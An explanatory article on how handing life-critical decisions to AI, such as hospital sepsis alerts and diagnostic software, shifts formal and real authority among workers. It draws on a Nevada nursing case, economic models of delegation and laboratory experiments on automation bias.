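# Delegating life-critical decisions to AI at work, and how it shifts authority among workers

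## What it means to hand a life-critical decision to a machine

Delegating life-critical decisions to AI means having software make, or start, choices on which someone's survival may depend. Hospitals use software to score patients by their risk of suddenly getting worse, emergency call centres use it to recognise a cardiac arrest while the caller is still on the line, and disaster agencies use forecasts to release aid before a flood arrives. A system that takes over part of a decision also changes the authority of the workers around it, although much of the research on such systems is about whether they are more accurate than people. Some workers gain a say over what happens to a patient, while others lose theirs and may still have to answer for the result.

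### A sepsis alert in Nevada

*AI enters the exam room*, published in Scientific American in February 2026, opens with an example from St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse with 14 years' experience, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While Hart listened to the crew's report, the hospital's electronic system flagged the woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to put her in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required.

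Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

Some details of this case are uncertain, and it cannot prove the nurse right and the software wrong. Perrone (2025), in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, an Associated Press report, gave a different ending, in which the doctor's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids. The hospital would not discuss the case, and said only that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Neither account records whether the woman had sepsis, and it is unclear whether the full dose would have harmed her.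 *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, a medical review, found no prospective study of the question, but several retrospective ones in which septic dialysis patients fared about the same on generous and on restricted fluids. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation*, a 2026 review, interprets the evidence on the standard dose in much the same way. Retrospective comparisons are weak evidence here because doctors may well give less fluid to the patients who look least able to tolerate it.

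In ordinary bedside care, one clinician often notices a problem, decides what to do about it, does it and answers for it. The Henderson case is also useful because these steps were divided. The software flagged possible sepsis, and Hart noticed the catheter. A protocol, then a charge nurse, then a doctor determined the treatment. Hart would have had to hang the bag of fluid, and his name would have come first in the record if the patient's lungs had filled.

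*Delegation* is giving a system the task of making or starting a decision that a person used to make. The sepsis alert started one, because without it someone on the staff would have had to suspect sepsis before anyone turned to the protocol. This definition is broad and close to the one for automation in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, in which a device accomplishes a function "formerly carried out by a human". Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, count a decision as delegated only when a system may carry out an action without a person authorising that particular case. Under their definition, the sepsis alert was only advice. The broader definition suits questions of authority better, because advice can determine what happens next even when nobody has to follow it.

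*Formal authority* is the recognised right to make a decision, given by rank, rule or law. *Real authority* is effective control over the decision, regardless of who has the formal right to make it. The hospital's statement describes the formal position, in which staff decide and software assists. For a few minutes in the emergency department, real authority lay largely with the alert and the protocol behind it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* similarly distinguishes decision support from "effective decision influence", which arises when clinicians routinely defer to a system or the institution makes it hard to deviate.

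*Accountability* is the duty to justify a decision and bear the consequences if it goes wrong. Nevada's nursing rules, *Chapter 632* of the Nevada Administrative Code (2019), require a registered nurse to verify that an order is appropriate before carrying it out. If Hart had given the fluids and the woman had come to harm, he would have had to explain why he went ahead after seeing the catheter. The rules also let nurses delegate care to qualified people, but hold the delegating nurse responsible for what those people do. Software is not a person in the sense meant by these delegation rules, and it does not hold a licence that could be revoked.

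A person *overrides* a system by setting aside what it recommends or does. Hart's refusal was only half an override, because he could withhold the fluids but had no authority to prescribe dopamine, and the patient still needed treatment. The override took full effect only because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The charge nurse's insistence looks like an example, but the nurse may have followed the alert without believing it, for fear of being blamed for breaking protocol. The anecdote doesn't show which motive the nurse had. Better training might correct misplaced trust in a machine, but it would do little for a nurse who fears the consequences of breaking a rule.

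### Who ordinarily decides

Hospital doctors diagnose and prescribe, and junior doctors usually need a senior doctor's approval for their decisions. Nurses carry out treatment. The Nevada Revised Statutes define professional nursing to include giving medication and treatment prescribed by an authorised practitioner, but not diagnosing or prescribing. But under the Nevada Administrative Code, nurses also check for documented contraindications, meaning recorded reasons why a treatment could be dangerous for this patient, and they may refuse an order provided they take appropriate action to keep the patient safe. Hart's refusal seems to be the kind these rules allow, even if his supervisor took it as defiance.

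The code also allows nurses to take orders only from physicians, physician assistants, dentists, podiatric physicians and advanced practice nurses. Charge nurses, who manage other nurses, are not on that list. The authority for the instruction to give fluids must therefore have come from elsewhere, probably the protocol. Under the Nevada code's definition, a "prescription" can be a facility's policy or procedure, or a written protocol that a prescriber has developed.

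Managers and senior clinicians exercise authority through protocols, deciding in advance for patients they will never meet. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), a hospital may use standing orders and protocols only if its medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders have approved them, and guidance from the American Medical Association (AMA) (2026) lists the same condition as still in force. Horty Springer (2019), a law firm that advises hospitals, adds that each standing order needs specific criteria for when staff are to carry it out. These criteria can bring software into the chain of command without anyone formally giving it authority. If a standing order uses a software alert as its criterion, whoever sets the alert's threshold, perhaps a vendor or a data team, helps decide which patients get the treatment.

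Emergency services assign authority by position more than by profession. In the Incident Command System, which US fire services and disaster agencies use, one incident commander sets the objectives and controls the resources, under authority from the responsible public officials. Section chiefs for operations, planning, logistics and finance report to the commander, and every responder has one supervisor. Responders normally raise objections through that supervisor, although a designated safety officer can stop a dangerous act immediately. The commander receives forecasts and model results as information, usually from the planning staff. The exception is a trigger, which is a threshold agreed in advance. When a forecast crosses it, an action starts without a new decision. As with a hospital protocol, the real choice is made earlier, at the meeting where officials agree on the threshold.

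### Degrees of delegation

The lightest form of delegation is advice, where the software gives a score or a recommendation and a person decides what to do with it. At Duke University's hospital, for example, nurses pass warnings from a tool called Sepsis Watch to emergency doctors.

A system may instead act unless a person vetoes it. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which classifies medical AI for US billing codes and which an expert panel revised in May 2026, describes such software as leaving clinicians "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action", for instance through an alert. A wearable defibrillator works in a similar way, but the patient holds the veto. When it detects a lethal heart rhythm, it sounds an alarm, then delivers a shock unless the wearer is conscious and presses a button to stop it.

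Some systems act with little human input. Scientific American mentions software that can adjust a patient's oxygen flow this way. In Appendix S, such actions continue until a clinician intervenes, and clinicians review the system's performance over many actions instead of approving each one. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation in general changes human activity and does not merely replace it. A nurse who used to set the oxygen now has to notice when the machine has set it badly, and has less practice at setting it than before.

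The remaining form of delegation is easy to miss because a person still makes every decision, but the system sets the default or the order of work, and anyone who departs from it must give a reason. The clearest example does not involve AI. Since 2015 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has graded hospitals on a bundle of sepsis treatments that includes 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight for patients with septic shock or certain other danger signs. Healio (2023) described the scoring as all-or-nothing, meaning a hospital gets no credit for a case if it misses one element, and reported a plan to tie the results to payment from fiscal year 2026.

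When the measure was introduced, the Quality Reporting Center (2015), which explains it to hospitals, told them that it was "not a mandate for care" and that physicians should use their best judgement. It confirmed in the same session that patients with end-stage kidney disease were not exempt. A doctor could therefore hold fluid back from such a patient, but this would count against the hospital's score. Smaller volumes of fluid began to count in January 2022, provided the clinician documented the reason, as ICD10monitor's *Important Update* explained.

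In the Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024), the default for a 75-kilogram patient is 2,250 millilitres of fluid. The exception allows an order for 1,000 if a note says that the patient has heart or kidney failure. But the reason has to come from the physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant who wrote the order. A bedside nurse like Hart, who was the first to see the catheter, cannot supply it.

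Hospitals then build the default into their software. At Houston Methodist, a clinician who marks on the order form that the dose is not 30 millilitres per kilogram must select a reason for the exception. At Loma Linda University Medical Center (LLUMC) in California, staff who see no sign of sepsis must select a reason before they can suspend the alert. Each step takes seconds, but a clinician in a crowded department can avoid the explanation by ordering the standard dose.

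Software can set the order of work without changing treatment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. That took nurses away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with care teams. Care teams can make every treatment decision while the alerts still determine where nurses spend their time.

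The table approximately matches these four forms to the autonomous levels in Appendix S and to the five levels that Liu and Liu propose: information (A0), advice (A1), execution after a human confirms it (A2), bounded delegated action (A3) and adaptive autonomous management (A4).

| What the system does | Appendix S | Liu and Liu's scale | What a person must do to get a different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
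| Advises | Level I | A0 or A1 | Decide otherwise |
| Acts unless vetoed | Level II | A3 | Cancel in time |
| Acts alone | Level III | A3 or A4 | Notice the problem and intervene |
| Sets the default or the order of work | No level of its own | A1 or A2 | Give a reason |

Both scales rank systems mainly by whether a human approves the action, so they rank default-setting low, although it can influence thousands of decisions a year. Liu and Liu partly allow for this by recording "decision influence" separately from the level. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in medicine, goes further and recommends reporting who sets the goals, who approves risky actions, who can override and who remains accountable, because a single autonomy label hides these differences.

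### How far delegation has gone

By late 2026 most clinical AI still advised, and the few systems that acted alone had narrow uses. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, from June 2026, describes current deployments as "substantially human-supervised" and expects broader delegation in the medium to longer term. Use of AI in general has spread much faster. In a 2026 AMA survey reported by JUCM, an urgent-care journal, 81% of physicians used AI in their work, about double the share in 2023, but the survey counted every professional use and did not measure who decides. The number of US billing codes classified under Appendix S has grown from one in 2021 to 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The codes include insulin dosing, but they cover software that assists as well as software that acts. A pilot in Utah lets a chatbot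 renew prescriptions, over the objections of physician associations, and regulators have licensed a few other systems to act alone. The AMA holds that agentic AI, meaning software that carries out several steps towards a goal by itself, must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce (2026) reported in Becker's Hospital Review in October. Doctors and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, published the same month, described handing over parts of a workflow as largely still to come.

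"AI" here covers very different kinds of software. The Loma Linda alert fires when a patient meets two standard criteria for inflammation and also shows a sign of infection or organ damage, a rule that a nurse could apply by hand. Other warning systems are statistical models fitted to past patients' records, and the newest are language models of the kind behind chatbots. The AMA declines to define "AI" and classifies software by the part its output plays in care, whether it is a rule-based expert system or uses machine learning. This makes sense for questions of authority, because a nurse ordered to follow an alert is in much the same position whatever produced it.

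The evidence is much older for some kinds of system than for others. Research on automation in cockpits and control rooms goes back decades, and hospitals have used statistical warning scores long enough to run trials of them. Most studies of language models in clinical work date from 2023 or later, and many tested models that developers have since replaced. There is very little evidence yet on how agents that act across several steps affect patients or staff, so most expectations about them rest on findings from older, simpler systems.

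## Economic theory: who should have the last word

The terms formal and real authority come from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) used them to explain why people at the top of an organisation so often approve whatever their subordinates propose. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects. Neither knows at the start which projects are good, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than picking at random. Each can put effort into finding out. If the boss succeeds, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal because she has no better alternative and expects to benefit from it. He then has real authority over the decision, although she still has formal authority.

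A boss could also give her subordinate the formal right to decide. He would then search harder for projects, since she could no longer overrule him after he had done the work. But he would sometimes choose a project that suits him better than her, even when she knows of a better one. Aghion and Tirole call this a trade-off between initiative and loss of control.

In this model, overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates. A boss who supervises many people has little time to look into each decision, and a boss with a deadline rationally settles for a quick check, so both tend to approve what reaches them. The doctor in charge of a crowded emergency department is both overloaded and short of time. Aghion and Tirole also analyse an arrangement close to software that acts unless a person vetoes it. The subordinate starts work without approval, and the boss can stop it later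 only at a cost, so she steps in only when letting it continue would cause a large loss.

Software can take the subordinate's place in this theory. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal right to sign off. The argument about initiative doesn't apply to software, though, because having the final say gives a nurse more reason to examine the patient carefully but doesn't make a program more accurate. Giving a program the final say can therefore change effort only among the people who work alongside it.

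### A manager, a worker and an AI

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to this situation. A manager gives the final say to either a worker or an AI, and the worker and the AI then look for the best option. The manager and the worker want slightly different things. For example, a doctor may favour an extra scan because it protects against a lawsuit, while the hospital would rather keep the scanner free.

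The manager's favourite option is worth B to the manager and βb to the worker. The worker's favourite is worth αB to the manager and b to the worker. The fractions α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well each side's favourite suits the other. If α is 0.8, the manager gets 80% of the best possible result when the worker's favourite is chosen. Doing nothing is worth zero to both, and some options are harmful.

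The AI has probability E of identifying the value of every option, and if it does, it recommends the manager's favourite. The worker chooses an effort level e, knowing E, and e is also the worker's probability of identifying these values. Effort places a personal burden g(e) on the worker, which rises more and more steeply as e increases. Whichever of the two lacks the final say can then report its findings, and the other decides.

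If the human decides, the payoffs are:

- Manager: e·αB + (1 − e)·E·B
- Worker: e·b + (1 − e)·E·βb − g(e)

A worker who finds the answer picks their own favourite. One who doesn't find it takes the AI's recommendation, if there is one.

If the AI decides, they are:

- Manager: E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB
- Worker: E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − g(e)

Here the AI picks the manager's favourite whenever it can, and the worker's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing.

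The worker keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Writing g′ for the cost of that extra bit of effort, eₕ for effort when the human decides and eₐ for effort when the AI decides, the conditions are:

- Human decides: (1 − βE)·b = g′(eₕ)
- AI decides: (1 − E)·b = g′(eₐ)

Workers put in less effort when the AI decides, because in a share E of cases they can't use the answer they find, however good it is. A worker with the final say can always use it. The AI still reduces that worker's effort somewhat, because its recommendation is a fallback worth βb to them, and a better fallback leaves them less to gain from looking. The incentive to look is stronger by (1 − β)·E·b when the worker has the final say, and this gap grows as the AI improves and as the worker's wishes move away from the manager's. Athey and colleagues call the loss of effort falling "asleep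 at the wheel".

The manager should let the AI decide if this brings a higher payoff. Dividing both payoffs by B gives

E + (1 − E)·α·eₐ ≥ α·eₕ + (1 − eₕ)·E

Taking E from both sides leaves (1 − E)·α·eₐ ≥ (α − E)·eₕ. When E is below α, dividing by (α − E)·eₐ and then dividing the top and bottom of the left side by α gives the rule:

(1 − E) / (1 − E/α) ≥ eₕ / eₐ

The left side measures how much the manager gains when the AI's choice prevails, and the right side measures how much this reduces effort. If E is at least α, the AI should decide regardless of the effect on effort, because even a worker who always finds the answer does no better for the manager than the AI.

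If the worker tries equally hard under both arrangements, the right side of this rule is 1, the left side is never below 1, and the AI should always decide. The model's only argument for human authority is therefore that it makes the worker try harder. It leaves out the reason most people would probably give, that a person can catch the machine's mistakes. In the basic model the AI either gives the right answer or gives none, whereas the sepsis alert in Henderson recommended a treatment without taking account of the dialysis catheter.

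### A worked example

If B and b are both 1, α is 0.8, β is 0.5 and the cost of effort is e²/2, then the marginal cost of effort is e. The worker's effort is therefore 1 − 0.5E when the worker has the final say and 1 − E otherwise.

| Chance the AI knows (E) | Effort, human decides | Effort, AI decides | Manager's payoff, human decides | Manager's payoff, AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | n/a | 0.800 | n/a |
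| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.720 | 0.688 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.832 |

At E = 0.6, for instance, the worker with the final say finds the answer 70% of the time, which is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the manager. The AI finds the answer in 60% of the remaining cases, which adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, for a total of 0.74. The AI should have the final say once E reaches two-thirds.

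Athey and colleagues mistakenly invert the effort ratio in the working paper's special case. With a quadratic cost like this one, the condition for AI authority then becomes αβ ≤ 1. Neither α nor β can exceed 1, so the AI would always have authority. The result above, that the human should decide for any E below two-thirds, follows from their own effort conditions.

With no AI at all, the manager's payoff is 0.800. An AI that has the right answer 40% or 60% of the time lowers that payoff under either arrangement, because the worker's reduced effort outweighs the AI's contribution. The AI improves on 0.800 only when E exceeds 0.75, and the manager then does best by letting the AI decide. Human authority with AI advice, the arrangement most hospitals say they have, is never the best choice in this example.

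That result depends heavily on how well workers do without AI. With b = 1, a worker without AI puts in full effort and always learns the answer, unlike a tired doctor on a night shift. If b is 0.5, the worker alone finds the answer only half the time, and the manager's payoff without AI drops to 0.400. An AI with E = 0.3 raises that payoff to 0.513 if the human decides and to 0.496 if the AI does. A middling AI can therefore help a great deal where workers often miss the answer on their own, even though it does harm where they already do very well.

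### Four kinds of AI, and the case for a worse one

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who should have the final say and whether the manager would want a better AI. *Replacement AI* is accurate enough to decide, and the manager should keep improving it until it needs no human. *Augmentation AI* advises a worker who keeps the final say. It suits cases where the AI is still fairly weak, the worker's goals are close to the manager's, and better advice does little to reduce the worker's effort. The manager also gains from every improvement to this type of AI.

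The other two kinds are designed to keep workers engaged. *Unreliable AI* has the final say, but the manager deliberately keeps it less accurate than it could be, so that workers know it will often fail to find an answer and stay alert. *Antagonistic AI* leaves the final say with the worker but has a built-in bias towards options the worker dislikes, so the worker has to find something better or accept the AI's choice. Athey explained in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) that people try harder if they are "not that happy with the outcome when they don't pay attention". Her example is a hiring manager who prefers applicants like himself. An AI without this bias would annoy him enough to make him read every application, if only to argue for his own candidates.

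A hospital could defend deliberately weakening an AI if patients' survival depends on the human and the machine together. If a weaker machine keeps the human attentive enough to save more patients, then more patients die with the stronger one. There is some evidence for this idea from recruiting, where decisions are not life-critical. Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reported that recruiters judged job applications less accurately with a better AI than with a worse one.

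The model gives the idea less support than the labels suggest. For the family of cost functions that Athey and colleagues use as their illustration, the manager's payoff can fall and then recover as E rises, but it never peaks in between, so the best choice is always the strongest AI available or none. In the worked example, the manager should leave an AI with E = 0.6 switched off rather than reduce it to 0.5. A deliberately mediocre AI is the best choice only if effort responds in some other way, for instance by dropping suddenly once accuracy passes a certain level. As far as the economic literature shows, hospitals have no measurements that would locate that level for their own staff. Waiting to install an AI until it is good enough is much easier to defend than installing it and making it worse.

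If a hospital weakened its AI, some patients would also die because it had switched off a warning, and they would gain nothing from the attention that other patients received. Workers' effort depends on how good they believe the AI to be, so weakening it in secret would not raise effort until staff noticed. In Dell'Acqua's model, workers who underrate an AI make better joint decisions with it because they put in more effort. A hospital could get the same effect by understating a good system's accuracy, but it would be deceiving its staff, who would learn the truth from experience.

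There are better ways to keep people attentive than paying them for accuracy. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies workers who check an AI that is wrong with probability p. To maintain a given level of effort with a fixed payment for each correct answer, an employer must raise expected pay at least in proportion to 1/p as p falls. The minimum expected pay is therefore ten times as high for an AI that errs once in a thousand cases as for one that errs once in a hundred. More elaborate payment rules have the same problem if they depend only on accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon identified the same difficulty, which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes as a paradox of human-AI contracting.

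As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting a small share of test cases in which the AI's answer is wrong and the manager knows the right one, and paying a bonus for catching the errors. Effort then depends on the share of planted cases and the size of the bonus, not on p, and the AI is not weakened on real cases. This would suit work such as reading scans, where a hospital could mix in old images that the software once got wrong. It would not suit a live emergency, because planting an error in a real patient's care would also weaken the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) suggests a bonus for deciding independently, since people may rationally accept an AI's answer even when their own would be better, if working it out takes too much effort. In a hospital, such a bonus might also reward needless overrides.

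### Delegating everything or one class of cases

Athey and colleagues consider one decision at a time, but hospitals usually delegate whole categories of decisions. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it makes sense to delegate to a system if one is unsure of both its beliefs and its values.

The conditions for handing over every possible decision are extreme. If the person and the system share the same values, the person must have what philosophers call total trust in the system's estimates. This means that for any quantity, such as the number of hours a patient will live, and any number t, a person who learns only that the system's estimate is at least t must then have an estimate of at least t too. If their values may also differ, the requirement is stricter. Once the person knows the system's exact beliefs and values,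 they must agree with its ranking of every pair of actions.

Delegating one class of cases requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a bet on it at a price they don't yet know. An adviser gives a 60% chance on days when it is certain to rain and a 40% chance on days when it is certain to stay dry. The adviser is far too cautious and will refuse some expensive bets that anyone who knew it was certain to rain would accept. Even so, whatever the price, the person never does worse by delegating than by relying on their own guess.

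A different example shows how misalignment can outweigh the benefit of better information. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she opens it. Bob can rule out one amount, and if he shared her values, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a box she would want shut or leaves shut one she would want opened. With Bob in charge, her average is 1.92, slightly less than she gets by deciding alone. His better information adds 0.33 to her average, and his different aims reduce it by 0.42.

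Herrmann and colleagues also consider what they call *reach*, the range of situations a system gets into. Software that scores every patient every few minutes covers cases that no nurse would have looked at, so comparing the two only on the nurse's usual cases can miss most of the software's benefit or harm. They assume that both sides weigh probabilities and payoffs with perfect consistency, which neither people nor neural networks do. They argue that the problem is harder with less consistent systems.

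These results favour the narrow forms of delegation that already exist. A patient can sensibly let a wearable defibrillator decide when to give a shock without trusting it with any other decision, and a disaster agency that agrees on a flood trigger has delegated one decision under stated conditions. Letting a system carry out many steps across a patient's care is closer to general delegation, and a good record on one step is weak evidence of how it will perform on the others.

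### Which workers gain

So far "the worker" has been a single person, but hospitals rank their staff by expertise. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, Journal of Political Economy, December 2025) models an economy in which people differ in how much they know. The less knowledgeable do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to the more knowledgeable, whose time is scarce. Nurses and junior doctors work in roughly this way when they call a senior doctor about a difficult case.

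Ide and Talamàs compare an AI that can only advise with an autonomous one that can also do routine work. Advisory AI helps the least expert workers most, because it gives them answers they would otherwise need from a senior colleague and can't take their jobs. Autonomous AI mainly helps the most expert workers, who can use it for routine work and spend their own time on problems it can't solve. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a rule that keeps AI advisory lowers output but makes the result more equal.

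The effect of autonomous AI on workers depends on how capable it is. If it knows only about as much as a routine worker, the best experts move to supervising machines, and the remaining workers have to take their questions to less able colleagues. The least expert workers then lose, unless the AI knows about as much as the most knowledgeable routine workers. If the AI knows as much as the people who solve the hard problems, both the least and the most expert workers gain, and some of the less able experts go back to routine work. Workers whose knowledge matches the AI's always lose. The most expert gain only while the AI knows less than the best human, and after that they lose too.

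The evidence that Ide and Talamàs cite fits this pattern loosely. An AI assistant in a customer support centre helped the less skilled agents most, whereas job postings for entry-level office work fell after ChatGPT appeared and postings for executives rose. However, they model wages and assume that people move freely between roles. A Nevada nurse who gets an excellent diagnosis from an advisory AI is still not allowed to diagnose or prescribe. The software might give her more real authority if doctors come to accept what she brings them, but the formal limits on her role would not change.

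### What the models leave out

None of these models includes enough people to describe a case like the one in Henderson. Aghion and Tirole discuss several bosses sharing authority over one subordinate, and find that this can strengthen or weaken the subordinate's position, depending on whose interests conflict. Athey and colleagues model only one manager and one worker, so their model can't represent AI moving authority from one worker to another, as when a charge nurse uses an alert to overrule a colleague.

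The model also omits legal liability. A worker gets b for their favourite option and βb for the manager's, whoever made the choice. But a clinician may expect more blame for a death after overriding the software than after following it. That would make following the AI attractive even to a clinician who had worked out a better answer, and formal authority would no longer encourage effort in the way Athey and colleagues describe. Aghion and Tirole discuss liability mainly as a source of evidence, since courts sometimes have to establish who really controlled a decision.

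The models also treat skill as fixed. In them, workers choose their effort afresh for each decision, and a year of leaving decisions to the AI doesn't make it harder to find the answer unaided. If skill does fade, an arrangement that looked best when the hospital installed the system may eventually leave the hospital with staff who can't take over when the AI fails. Athey and colleagues also assume that workers never quit. Aghion and Tirole take that possibility more seriously and argue that organisations should delegate decisions that matter a lot to the worker and little to the boss, partly because people accept a job more readily if they control the things they care about.

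Despite these gaps, the theory makes testable predictions. It predicts that people will put in less effort when the AI has the final say than when they have it, and even less as the AI becomes more accurate. They will approve more recommendations without checking when they are busy. Introducing a middling AI will sometimes reduce joint performance, especially among staff who were already good. AI advice will help the least expert workers most. Where workers and managers want different things, Aghion and Tirole's model implies that workers will withhold information from whoever can overrule them. In a hospital, they might enter fewer observations into the record that the software reads.

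Direct evidence on these points is still thin. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), which collected findings on how workplaces use AI, had only nine pieces of direct evidence on who holds decision authority. Authority is also hard to measure by counting overrides, the obvious method. Aghion and Tirole warned in 1997 that subordinates who expect a refusal stop making proposals, so a low count of overruled proposals can hide a great deal of control. If nurses on a ward almost never override the software, the system may be excellent, or the nurses may have learned that objecting has no effect.

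## Laboratory experiments: how people use and hand over to AI in emergencies

Economic models predict how a worker will behave alongside an AI, but researchers have to observe people to find out whether they behave that way. In a laboratory, researchers can give someone a patient's record and an AI's advice, include cases where the advice is badly wrong, and see whether the person follows the record or the advice. No patient is at risk, so researchers can study failures that no hospital would knowingly allow.

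### Nurses with good and bad advice

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, published one of the largest experiments of this kind in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They recruited 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant played a nurse monitoring patients remotely and judged ten cases from past patients' records. They saw the patient's basic details, vital signs and laboratory results, then rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would soon need emergency care. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who did need emergency care and low ratings to those who didn't.

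The researchers varied the AI help that came with the display. Participants sometimes had no AI. In other cases they saw the AI's prediction, given as a percentage chance of an emergency, AI annotations that pointed out the relevant data as a form of explanation, or both.

According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. A score can fall by more than 100% if it can drop below zero, for instance when people worry more about stable patients than about those in danger, so the figure doesn't mean the AI misled every participant.

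By a rough calculation, this imbalance means that advice does more harm than good once more than about 35% of it is bad. The calculation assumes that good advice always adds 55% and bad advice always takes away 100%, both from the same baseline. Most errors in practice are milder than the worst ones in the experiment, so a real system could probably be wrong more often before staff were better off without it. But the calculation also assumes that a missed emergency is no worse than a false alarm, which few nurses would accept.

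Explanations made little difference. In some cases the annotations drew attention to vital signs that did not support the AI's prediction, and participants followed the prediction anyway. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) likewise reports that explanations did not consistently offset the harm from poor predictions. This counts against the common hope that nurses who can see the reasons behind a score will notice when it is wrong. The finding may partly reflect the display, though. The team tested one style of annotation against one very prominent bar, and a fainter bar or a written warning might have produced a different result.

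Participants had all the formal authority in this experiment because only their own ratings counted, but they still gave much of their real authority to the prediction. No protocol required them to follow it and no charge nurse insisted on it, so people can evidently defer to a machine without fearing punishment. In Henderson, fear of blame may have strengthened an existing tendency to defer.

The result is less certain for experienced staff. The analysis accounted for clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how a nurse with 14 years on the wards would behave. Students are also used to exercises in which the information on the screen is there to help them. The ratings don't show whether a participant stopped looking at the vital signs, as the theory of falling effort predicts, or studied them carefully and then trusted the bar more.

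Neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better in every case. The team therefore proposes that developers of AI for safety-critical work should, at a minimum, test people and AI together and include cases where the AI performs badly as well as cases where it performs well. A hospital that tests only the software learns how often the AI is wrong, but not how often nurses will go along with its mistakes.

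### Specialists who discount the machine

Radiologists seem to make a different mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists assess X-ray cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not reliably do so, because the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and treated the two as independent evidence even when both came from the same features of the image.

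A made-up example shows how these errors interact. Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4, and the AI gives a result that multiplies them by 6. What the radiologist should conclude depends on how much the two overlap:

- If the AI has picked up something entirely separate from the shadow, both multipliers apply. The odds become 24 to 9, or a 73% chance of disease.
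- If the AI's result already includes everything the radiologist saw, only the AI's multiplier applies. The odds become 6 to 9, or 40%.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap and gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies by 4 and then by the square root of 6, arriving at about 52%. That is too low in the first case and too high in the second. The same habit can therefore look like too little trust in the AI with one patient and too much with another, so persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would improve the first diagnosis and worsen the second.

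Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless these errors can be corrected, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. For most scans, that would end the usual arrangement, in which a radiologist decides with advice from AI. It would also give whoever sets the rule for which scans go to the AI more influence over diagnoses than any single radiologist, a shift in authority the experiment didn't examine.

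It is hard to say why the nursing students relied on the AI while the radiologists discounted it. The radiologists were specialists judging the kind of image they read every day, most of the nursing participants were still in training, and the tasks and displays also differed. No experiment has varied all of these factors with the same group of people, so a hospital can't assume that its staff will err in one direction.

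### Whether the AI decides better

The argument for handing decisions to an AI is that it may decide better than people do. Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, strongly supports part of that argument.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the test. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters in which a doctor or AI decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, answers from the case file. MAI-DxO, a system that organises the work of existing language models, raised their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

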